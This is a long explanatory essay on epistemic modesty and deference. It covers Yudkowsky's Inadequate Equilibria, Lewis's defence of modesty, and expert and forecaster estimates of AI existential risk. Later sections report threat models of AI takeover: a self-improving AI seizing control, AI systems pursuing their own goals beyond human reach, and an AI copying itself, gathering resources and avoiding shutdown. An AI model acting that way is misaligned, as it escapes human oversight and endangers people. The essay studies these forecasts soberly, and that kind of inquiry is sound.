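Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan, which he believed had created too little money and cost the country trillions of dollars in lost growth. A friend asked how he could know this, since Japan also had an ageing population, few women in work and heavy regulation. Yudkowsky replied that he had read economists' blogs, particularly Scott Sumner's, and judged that the Bank's critics had the better argument, rather than working out the answer himself. Only the Bank could change the policy, and its governors would earn no bonus if the economy grew. Investors couldn't profit from knowing better either, because share prices already reflected the bad policy.

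Alexander illustrates the governors' incentives with invented scores. A boom earns a central banker 10 points under either policy. A slump earns him 0 if he kept money tight, which other central bankers consider responsible, and −10 if he made it loose. If tight money gives a 40% chance of a boom, his expected score is 4 points, and loose money would need to give a 70% chance to match it. So he may refuse to try loose money even if he knows it is better for the country.

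In 2013 the Bank of Japan's new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reported that the economy, which had been shrinking, immediately began growing at an inflation-adjusted 2.3%, and he took this as confirmation.

Matthew Barnett (2023) checked the official figures in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*. Apart from the slump after the financial crisis, real output had not been falling before 2013. It grew by about 2% that year, but Barnett saw no clear change in the trend after Kuroda took over. The Bank of Japan aimed for 2% inflation but did not sustain it until 2022.

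Barnett did not conclude that printing money was a mistake. In response to the criticism, Sumner said that "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive but that there was still good evidence the policy had helped. Unemployment had fallen to very low levels, and even steady growth was a sign of improvement because the working-age population was growing more slowly. The policy also never produced the intended inflation, so it was arguably not a full test of the theory.

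Japan's economy was worth about $5 trillion a year, so an extra percentage point of growth would have added about $50 billion in the first year. If the Bank had held growth down by a point for ten years, the losses would have totaled about $2.75 trillion, so Yudkowsky's figure isn't absurd. But an economy that far below its capacity should have grown unusually fast once the Bank corrected its mistake, and Japan's did not.

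The argument about incentives still holds after Barnett's correction, since the Bank's governors still had little to gain from getting policy right. The correction does more to weaken the claim that an amateur can tell which economists to believe. Yudkowsky may have picked the right ones, but he mistook the outcome for proof that he had. Few people had much to gain from checking his figures either, and Barnett's post came more than five years after the book.

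### A house full of lamps

The other main example is medical. Yudkowsky's wife, Brienne, had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns every winter. Sitting in front of a light box for an hour a day hadn't helped, but a stay in sunny Chile had. Yudkowsky reasoned that she needed more light and hung 130 LED bulbs in their home for about $600. Her symptoms mostly disappeared in the first winter and partly in the second, when she used fewer lamps.

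Yudkowsky had found no published test of the idea. He thought it at least as likely that nobody had tried it as that doctors had considered it and found a flaw, which is what a modest person might infer. He saw little reason to expect medical research to be thorough about mood disorders. He also thought it better to spend the $600 than to agonize over his competence.

This last point is good, but a modest person can accept it too. Someone who gave the lamps only a 10% chance of working should still buy them if a cure is worth more than $6,000 to him. The example shows that outsiders should run cheap experiments on themselves, not that they should trust their own judgment over a doctor's.

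Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues (2022) later tested the idea in *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder*, a randomized trial of very bright light throughout a room. In *Let's give people with winter depression*, which announced the results, they thanked readers of LessWrong and the effective altruism community, a network of people looking for the best ways to help others, for inspiring the trial. According to *The Role of Water-Soluble Vitamins and Vitamin D in Prevention and Treatment*, a 2024 review, the 62 participants used either a bright room for six hours a day or a standard light box for half an hour. Both groups improved by similar amounts.

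So the idea was worth testing, and the treatment seems about as good as the usual one. The trial provides no evidence that more light works better for the average patient. It also doesn't show whether many lamps can help people for whom a light box has failed, as happened in Yudkowsky's home. He had predicted that the treatment would often be worth trying but probably not work reliably.

### The attack on modesty

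Yudkowsky also argues against modesty directly. One of its defenders had suggested to him that people should think of their brains as randomly assigned boxes that produce opinions, so that nobody could start by assuming his own box was better than average. Yudkowsky answered that he had not assumed this. He had studied probability and the common errors of reasoning, practised avoiding them, and watched other people make them. The usual response is that a crackpot could make the same claims.

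He calls the principle behind this response Rule M. Under Rule M, anyone who thinks he reasons unusually well must assume he is wrong as often as such people are on average, whether he relies on scripture or on Bayesian statistics. Yudkowsky objects that this throws away evidence. A Bayesian should ask how often people are right given everything he knows about himself, including his methods.

The rule also gives strange results. If people are dreaming a third of the times they believe they are awake, anyone who believes he is awake should think there is a 33% chance that he is asleep. This is a more formal version of Yudkowsky's 2006 argument about the dreamer. The example of the superintelligence that must conclude it is a psychiatric patient also reappears.

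Yudkowsky also objects to the way people apply the rule. He asked the man with the theory of boxes why he didn't believe in God, as most people's boxes lead them to. "Just no," the man said. Yudkowsky asked why he couldn't then say "just no" to a popular interpretation of quantum mechanics. If the man answered that only the opinions of leading scientists count, a believer could say the same of priests. At some point the modest person trusts his own judgment about whom to follow, though he tells others not to trust theirs.

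Yudkowsky does defer to some people. He and his colleague Anna Salamon once disagreed about how to teach people to abandon failing projects. He wanted to write a careful script for local groups to use, and she wanted to find volunteers and improvise. The script took two months and failed badly. He concluded that Salamon could be right to disagree with him after hearing his reasons, even when his usual way of judging such disputes favoured him. He now hesitates to disagree with her or with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He had wrongly told himself to write Bostrom off for staying in academia, but Bostrom went on to found a successful research institute.

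Yudkowsky says modesty wouldn't have helped him in the dispute with Salamon, because outsiders would have thought he had the better record in teaching rationality. One reader replied that a modest person would have trusted neither of them and asked an experienced teacher instead. That seems fair, although Yudkowsky could say he would still have had to decide which teacher to ask.

Yudkowsky suggests that two motives draw people to modesty. One is fear of failure, which makes people reluctant to attempt anything they might get wrong. The other is a wish to protect the social order by rebuking anyone who claims more than their status allows, such as an amateur with a new treatment for depression. Alexander finds this unconvincing. When someone who has never taken a maths class claims to have proved a famous conjecture, people doubt it because such proofs are nearly always wrong. He thinks it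 more likely that people sometimes misapply a rule that usually works. Even if Yudkowsky is right about the motives, the rule could still be a good one.

### Lewis's defence

Gregory Lewis, then a researcher on catastrophic biological risks, published a defence of modesty in October 2017, as the book's first chapters were coming out. He argues that people should give their own view no more weight than that of any other equally capable person, and less than an expert's.

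His basic case has two equals, Adam and Beatrice, who have discussed whether a tree is an oak. Adam says 80% and Beatrice 40%. Oliver, who knows nothing about trees but knows that they are equally reliable, should say 60%. If they had the same dispute about ten thousand trees, Oliver would do better by splitting the difference than by favouring either of them. Adam and Beatrice know everything that Oliver knows about their reliability, so Lewis thinks they should do as he does. Adam may protest that this ignores his reasons, but his 80% already includes them. If he moves to 60% and then back up a little because of the shape of the leaves, he counts the leaves twice. (Lewis accepts that plain averaging fails in cases like Finney's coins, and offers it as an approximation.)

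For most questions this means finding the relevant experts, believing them if they agree and being unsure if they don't. Lewis gives the example of someone who has taken one economics course and thinks he has a decisive argument against the minimum wage. In a poll, 38 American economists were fairly evenly divided on whether the minimum wage would harm employment. The economists have all taken that course, so they presumably know something he doesn't.

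Even if an outsider can show that the experts are biased, Lewis wants him to explain why his own judgment is better. If ideology distorts economics, it probably distorts amateur economics too, and the professionals still know more. A drug company that only wants favourable results will still find them easier to get if its drug works. Someone who has new evidence should predict what the experts would think after seeing it, and adopt that view. If he shows it to them and they hardly change their minds, he should conclude that the evidence was weaker than he thought.

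Unlike the man with the theory of boxes, Lewis doesn't exempt religion. At Carl Shulman's urging, he published the probabilities his method gives: 10% for the existence of God, 0.5% for the resurrection of Jesus and one in a million for extrasensory perception. He gives more weight to better-informed people, and he doesn't simply count believers, because most of them didn't reach their belief independently. Rule M would forbid these adjustments, so Yudkowsky's reductios don't refute Lewis, but the adjustments require a lot of judgment. Lewis admits that working out whose opinion counts can look much like arguing about the question itself, and that it gives many chances to fudge the answer.

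### Impressions and beliefs

If everybody deferred, who would discover anything? Lewis's answer is that people should keep two estimates. An impression is what someone would believe from his own reasoning alone. An all-things-considered belief is what he believes after allowing for other people's opinions. (Lewis used clumsier terms, and Claire Zabel suggested "impressions" in reply.)

People should usually share their impressions, because reporting only the final belief can mislead others. Suppose Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% after hearing Adam's 80%, and reports only the new figure. A third person, Charlie, whose own impression is 40%, will average 80%, 60% and 40% to get 60%. The three impressions average about 53%, and Charlie's figure is higher because it counts part of Adam's opinion twice.

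The distinction also allows a modest person to work on an unpopular theory. He can build the best case for it, tell people that it looks right to him, and still believe that he is probably wrong. The work can be worthwhile because if many people explore unlikely ideas, some will find something. Lewis quotes Sumner, the economist whose authority Yudkowsky relied on when he was so sure about Japan, as seeing his own job this way. Sumner argues for his own theory, but says that if he were made dictator he would carry out the consensus policy.

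This solution may be hard to follow in practice. Lewis concedes that few people may be able to spend years on a theory they expect to be false, and that overconfidence may help scientists make discoveries. He would accept their overconfidence as a drawback and let more sober people judge their ideas.

### Can outsiders tell when the experts are wrong?

In the discussion of his essay, Lewis reduced his dispute with Yudkowsky to two claims. The first is that experts fail often enough for a reasonable outsider to do better in a good number of cases. The second is that outsiders can reliably tell which cases those are. If either claim is false, an outsider may still investigate his idea, but he should believe the experts in the meantime.

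Lewis thought Yudkowsky's evidence for this was weak. The book offers an argument about Japan borrowed from a recognized economist, and a treatment tried on one patient. It also mentions a failure, Yudkowsky's endorsement of the writer Gary Taubes's theory of obesity. Lewis compared even good contrarians to venture capitalists, whose bets succeed more often than chance but still mostly fail. He thought that when such a person attacks a consensus, others should become less confident in it without adopting his view. Shulman credited Yudkowsky with some striking successes, but also thought he was too quick to assume that institutions were broken and should look harder for good reasons behind what they do.

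Hanson's review, *Why Be Contrarian?*, separates two claims that the book treats together. He agrees that individuals can often improve on official advice for their own purposes. A driver with a GPS can find a better route than the road signs suggest, because officials place some signs to keep traffic away from local residents. The lamps fit this pattern. But Yudkowsky also says that his readers can often pick the right side in a dispute between experts, as he believed he had done with Japan, and broken institutions don't show that readers can do this. They would have to be better at judging who is right than the experts who disagree, not just better than the general public. Hanson found no evidence in the book that knowing about Bayes's rule or common biases makes anyone that good.

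Yudkowsky comes closest to an answer when he says the standard isn't very high. In many experiments about 10% of undergraduates don't show the bias in question, and he thinks he can match them with practice. He grants that many people who go looking for dissenting experts end up trusting faith healers. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, another chapter of the book, he warns that a sloppy reasoner "will detect inadequacy every time" they look for it. These warnings are sensible, but avoiding a bias in a laboratory is very different from judging a dispute over monetary policy.

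Yudkowsky had said that he would take modesty seriously if he saw modest people accomplish great things. Alexander objects that this test leaves out the mistakes modesty prevents, because nobody becomes famous for avoiding them. His father used to come home from sales presentations convinced that he should buy a time-share, a part-ownership of a holiday home. He never found the flaw in the pitch, but he didn't buy, because his family reminded him that people who bought one regretted it. Alexander compares Yudkowsky's book to one that tells everybody to buy lots of shares but is addressed only to the investor Warren Buffett.

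Yudkowsky gives a partial reply in the book. He cites a programmers' saying that no language makes it hard to write bad code, and argues that no advice about reasoning can keep crackpots from misusing it. This is true, but Alexander's father was an ordinary person, not a crackpot, and he still found a bad argument convincing. Advice for ordinary people should account for how often that happens.

Aaronson, in his *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, questions the book's theory of why institutions fail. He estimates that in about two-thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracies, the trouble was one person who could have solved the problem without giving anything up but chose not to. Yudkowsky could answer that incentives explain why nobody replaces that person. But if Aaronson is right, one of Lewis's two claims becomes stronger and the other weaker. Institutions would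 fail even more often than the book suggests, but studying their incentives would be less useful for predicting where they fail.

Lewis credits Pablo Stafforini with a way to test a particular case. A contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's argument. If the expert moves substantially toward the contrarian's view, the sceptic pays the fee, and otherwise the contrarian does. The test avoids some of the pressures that Yudkowsky blames, since an outside economist reading in private has no policy to defend. It would not help much if the whole profession had learned the same mistake.

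## Whose estimates of AI risk deserve deference?

Hanson and Yudkowsky themselves disagreed at length in late 2008 about how suddenly AI would advance, in a debate on Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might learn to improve its own design, use the better design to make further improvements, and grow within weeks from something nobody noticed into something that could take over the world. He added that his main argument would still hold if this took two years. Hanson also thought machines might speed up economic growth enormously in the next century, but he expected the gains to come from many small innovations that leak from one developer to another, so no project would get far ahead.

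Hanson and Yudkowsky both knew Aumann's theorem well, but neither changed his view much during their debate. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts, including several about why they couldn't agree.

### Two students of disagreement

Hanson pointed out that most AI researchers and growth economists would reject Yudkowsky's forecast. He asked what Yudkowsky knew that they didn't, and why, if he had such revolutionary clues, he couldn't tell anyone. Hanson also noted that the forecast is flattering to people who hope to be the next Einstein, because it implies that a few deep insights would be more valuable than ever before.

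Yudkowsky thought Hanson's economic models treated AIs as cheaper people and left out the effects of being able to enlarge or redesign a mind. Hanson said he distrusted abstractions that specialists hadn't tested. Yudkowsky doubted that this was Hanson's real reason, since his own model of growth with machine intelligence seemed no better tested. Hanson replied that economists had spent decades on growth models and were the best judges. Yudkowsky answered that all their experience was with human beings. They discussed asking an economist to referee, much as Stafforini suggests, but Yudkowsky's candidate had done little research on growth and Hanson's had already read and liked Hanson's paper.

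In a post called *The Mechanics of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky tried to explain how this happens. Suppose you have evidence that a fair coin landed heads, with a strength of 4 to 1, so you say 80%. Someone with independent evidence hears you and says 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. If he took your evidence at full strength, his own must favour tails by 12 to 1, and you should adopt his 25%. But perhaps he thinks you overrate your evidence and counts it as only 2 to 1. In that case his own favours tails by only 6 to 1. If you still think yours deserves 4 to 1, you should say 40%. (Yudkowsky's post gives 57%, which seems to be a slip.)

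The two of you are now arguing about how far to trust you. You know more about your own thinking than he does, but you also have more reason to flatter yourself. Yudkowsky thought that arguments at this level trail off into "psychoanalysis and noise". You can still justify holding out by saying that your opponent's arguments are clearly bad, that he clearly hasn't taken in the arguments against his view, or that he clearly trusts himself too much. Yudkowsky noted that creationists say all of this about scientists. Hanson added that if you knew your opponent would hold out only when one of these complaints was clearly true of you, you would back down as soon as he held out. So if you keep disagreeing, you must also believe that he holds out too easily.

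They debated again in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. The audience favoured Yudkowsky's side by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson's by 33 to 32 afterwards. The clearest effect was that 20 fewer people took a side. Hanson counted this as a win but said that contrarians usually win such debates.

Both made predictions that have held up poorly. Several companies have developed AI in close competition, using enormous amounts of computing power, which fits Hanson's picture better. But today's AI draws little on computer copies of human brains, which Hanson expected to come first, or on Cyc, a project he liked that aimed to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand.

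### What AI researchers say

An outsider who follows Lewis's advice would start with the experts. In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, and Grace and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The group asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered this question, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very high figures. Even without the most extreme 10% of answers, the estimates ranged from 0% to 70%.

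The result doesn't depend much on the phrasing. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that researchers saw four versions of the question between them, and that three produced a median of 5% and the other 10%. AI Impacts had not published its 2024 survey results by October 2025. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That suggests considerable worry, but it can't replace the 2023 probabilities because it is an opinion about policy.

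These people may not be the right experts. Only about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the survey with effective altruism, whose critics say that speculation about extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. Those critics may be right about priorities, but their objection doesn't bear on whether 5% is too high. A more basic problem is that researchers can publish papers on AI without being good at forecasting its effects on the world.

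Deferring to people who specialize in the risks creates the opposite problem, since many of them chose the subject because they were already worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much this self-selection might matter. People who came to a talk at Harvard answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before it began, and their mean answer was 50.5%. Their median was ten times that of the AI Impacts survey. The wording and the date also differed, so the whole gap can't be attributed to self-selection, but it is too large to ignore.

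An outsider can find a famous person to support almost any estimate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yudkowsky's is above 95%, and that of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, is 10–20%. These people also aren't all estimating the same thing. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include lesser disasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 46% for Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. This was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future, by any route, within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

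Christiano has since become much more worried. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he put it at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He meant a takeover in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and people would be as helpless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton, the host, said superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

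A few days later Christiano said that the risk of AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano cited the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. Christiano also called for AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they had better security, and admitted that few people shared this view.

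A modest outsider should estimate the risk at more than 5%, because the researchers in the AI Impacts survey answered three years before the results that alarmed Christiano and would probably give a higher figure now. Christiano's change of mind alone isn't enough to work out how much higher. The outsider shouldn't simply adopt his figure, since he is one expert among many.

### When informed people talk it over

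Experts can keep disagreeing about AI risk even after hearing each other's reasons. In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and 80 specialists in particular risks. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them, with prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. At the end, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and the median AI specialist gave it 3%, a gap that months of discussion had hardly narrowed.

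The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried participants were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They read each other's arguments, talked together and looked for the facts that would change their minds. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

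*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* considers several explanations for the disagreement. It found little sign that either side had misunderstood the other, and the two sides did not differ greatly about the next few years. The participants had looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close the gap by only about one percentage point out of twenty.

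Most of the gap came from what the two groups expected after 2030 and from a more general difference in outlook. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and wanted strong evidence before predicting a break with the past. The worried group gave more weight to arguments about what a new kind of intelligent agent might do. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would lead to extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also highlights this similarity. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon AI will become dangerous.

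This is roughly what Cowen and Hanson would predict for people with different priors. The participants had shared their evidence and could describe each other's reasoning, but they disagreed about what probability to start from and how much an argument should change it.

By 2025 some of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to the results that AI achieved on a set of tests, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The specialists had given 24.6%. Both groups had badly underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. Over the full range of questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who worried more about extinction were no better at short-term forecasting than those who worried less.

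These results justify trusting the specialists more about the speed of AI progress. They don't show that the specialists are right about extinction, because someone can foresee how capable AI will be and still misjudge whether people can control it. But a sceptic who put the risk at 0.12% mainly because he expected slow progress should now raise his estimate.

### Ten percent or two?

An outsider who trusts both groups equally still needs to combine 20% with 0.12%, and the result depends heavily on which average they use, the question Hanson raised. The plain average is about 10%. The alternative is to convert the probabilities to odds, 0.25 and about 0.0012, then multiply them and take the square root, which gives odds of about 0.017, or a probability of 1.7%. A government might reasonably treat a 10% risk very differently from a 1.7% risk.

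The plain average makes sense if one group has the right way of thinking about AI and the outsider can't tell which. There is then a 50% chance that the risk is 20%, and the tiny risk in the other case adds almost nothing to the average. The geometric mean of the odds is more natural if both groups are making noisy estimates of the same quantity and tend to be wrong by some multiple. But it gives a lot of influence to anyone who claims to be extremely sure. If the sceptics had said 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the plain average would still be 10%, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to about 0.17%.

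The multiplicative rule of Easwaran and colleagues would give 0.03%, which is lower than either group's estimate. As with the die, the rule wrongly treats a starting point, here the sceptics' low one, as new evidence.

Since the institute found that the groups differ mostly in outlook, the plain average seems the better choice here. But its result depends almost entirely on the more worried group, so anyone who uses it has to be especially careful about whom they include.

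### Yudkowsky's record

Many people who worry about AI have taken their views partly from Yudkowsky. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued that they should be wary of this. He thought Yudkowsky's arguments deserved serious attention, but that Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster was mixed at best and that he tended to hold dramatic views too confidently.

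Garfinkel's earliest examples date from around the turn of the century, when Yudkowsky was about twenty. Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnology, the engineering of machines on the scale of molecules, would soon threaten human extinction. He also thought his small team could probably build an AI as capable as a human by about 2010. Garfinkel then turned to the debate with Hanson, in which Yudkowsky was confident that progress would be sudden, happen in one place and not need much computing power. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had treated the early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they still had important gaps.

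Readers objected that it was unfair to hold forecasts Yudkowsky made as a young man against him, especially ones he had disowned, and that Garfinkel had left out his successes, such as seeing long before most people that AI would matter. One commenter thought Hanson came out of the 2008 debate worse than Yudkowsky, although both had done far better than most technology forecasters. Others pointed out that researchers still disagreed about whether progress would be sudden, so Garfinkel couldn't count Yudkowsky's forecast of sudden progress as a failure.

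The most interesting objection was that deference can be useful for finding good ideas, not only for getting accurate probabilities. Suppose Yudkowsky's probabilities are twice as high as they should be. That would be a terrible record for a forecaster, but someone deciding which research to fund might still learn more from him than from a cautious person with few ideas, by correcting for his overconfidence and keeping his ideas. Defenders of Garfinkel replied that being an original thinker and having reliable probabilities are different things, and that his post was about the probabilities. Both sides seem right, and their advice is compatible, since a reader can learn from Yudkowsky's arguments without adopting his 95% estimate. Garfinkel later wrote that he should have either dropped his overall claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly.

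Since then Yudkowsky has had one notable success. In early 2022, he and Christiano recorded how likely they thought it was that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16% and Christiano said 8%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached that standard by solving five of the six problems. The superforecasters in the institute's tournament had put the probability at 2.3%, and the specialists had put it at 8.6%.

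Yudkowsky gave the outcome twice the probability that Christiano did, so it favours him by 2 to 1. If you had thought them equally likely to be the better forecaster of AI progress, you might now put about 67% on Yudkowsky. That is a modest change, and he also thought the result would probably not happen. Christiano had given less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem, and neither company's system solved it in 2025. A good forecast about mathematics is also weak evidence about whether AI will kill everyone.

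### One opinion counted many times

People who study AI risk read the same essays, work in the same few organisations and hear each other's estimates. If ten of them say 50%, their agreement may therefore be no stronger evidence than one person's estimate.

Suppose ten sceptics have each worked out independently that the risk is 1%. Ten worried researchers say 50%, but nine of them took the figure from the tenth. The average of all twenty estimates is 25.5%. If the outsider counts the shared 50% estimate only once, the average falls to about 5.5%. In practice the nine have probably checked some of the reasoning, so their agreement is worth something and the right answer lies between the two averages. The sceptics' estimates may not be fully independent either. Superforecasters have learned similar habits, such as starting from how often comparable things have happened, and may all make the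 same mistake when nothing comparable has happened.

A member of such a community has some reason to trust his colleagues more than strangers, because he knows which of them are careful. But he also shares more of their evidence, so he learns less from hearing that they agree with him. Lewis's advice to report impressions separately from all-things-considered beliefs would help, if people can still tell the two apart after years of talking to each other.

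Language models are an extreme case of estimates that agree closely but may not be independent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Surveys, experts, forecasters or the like are mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written. Newer models' answers are closer together than older models' answers, perhaps only because the newer models share more training data.
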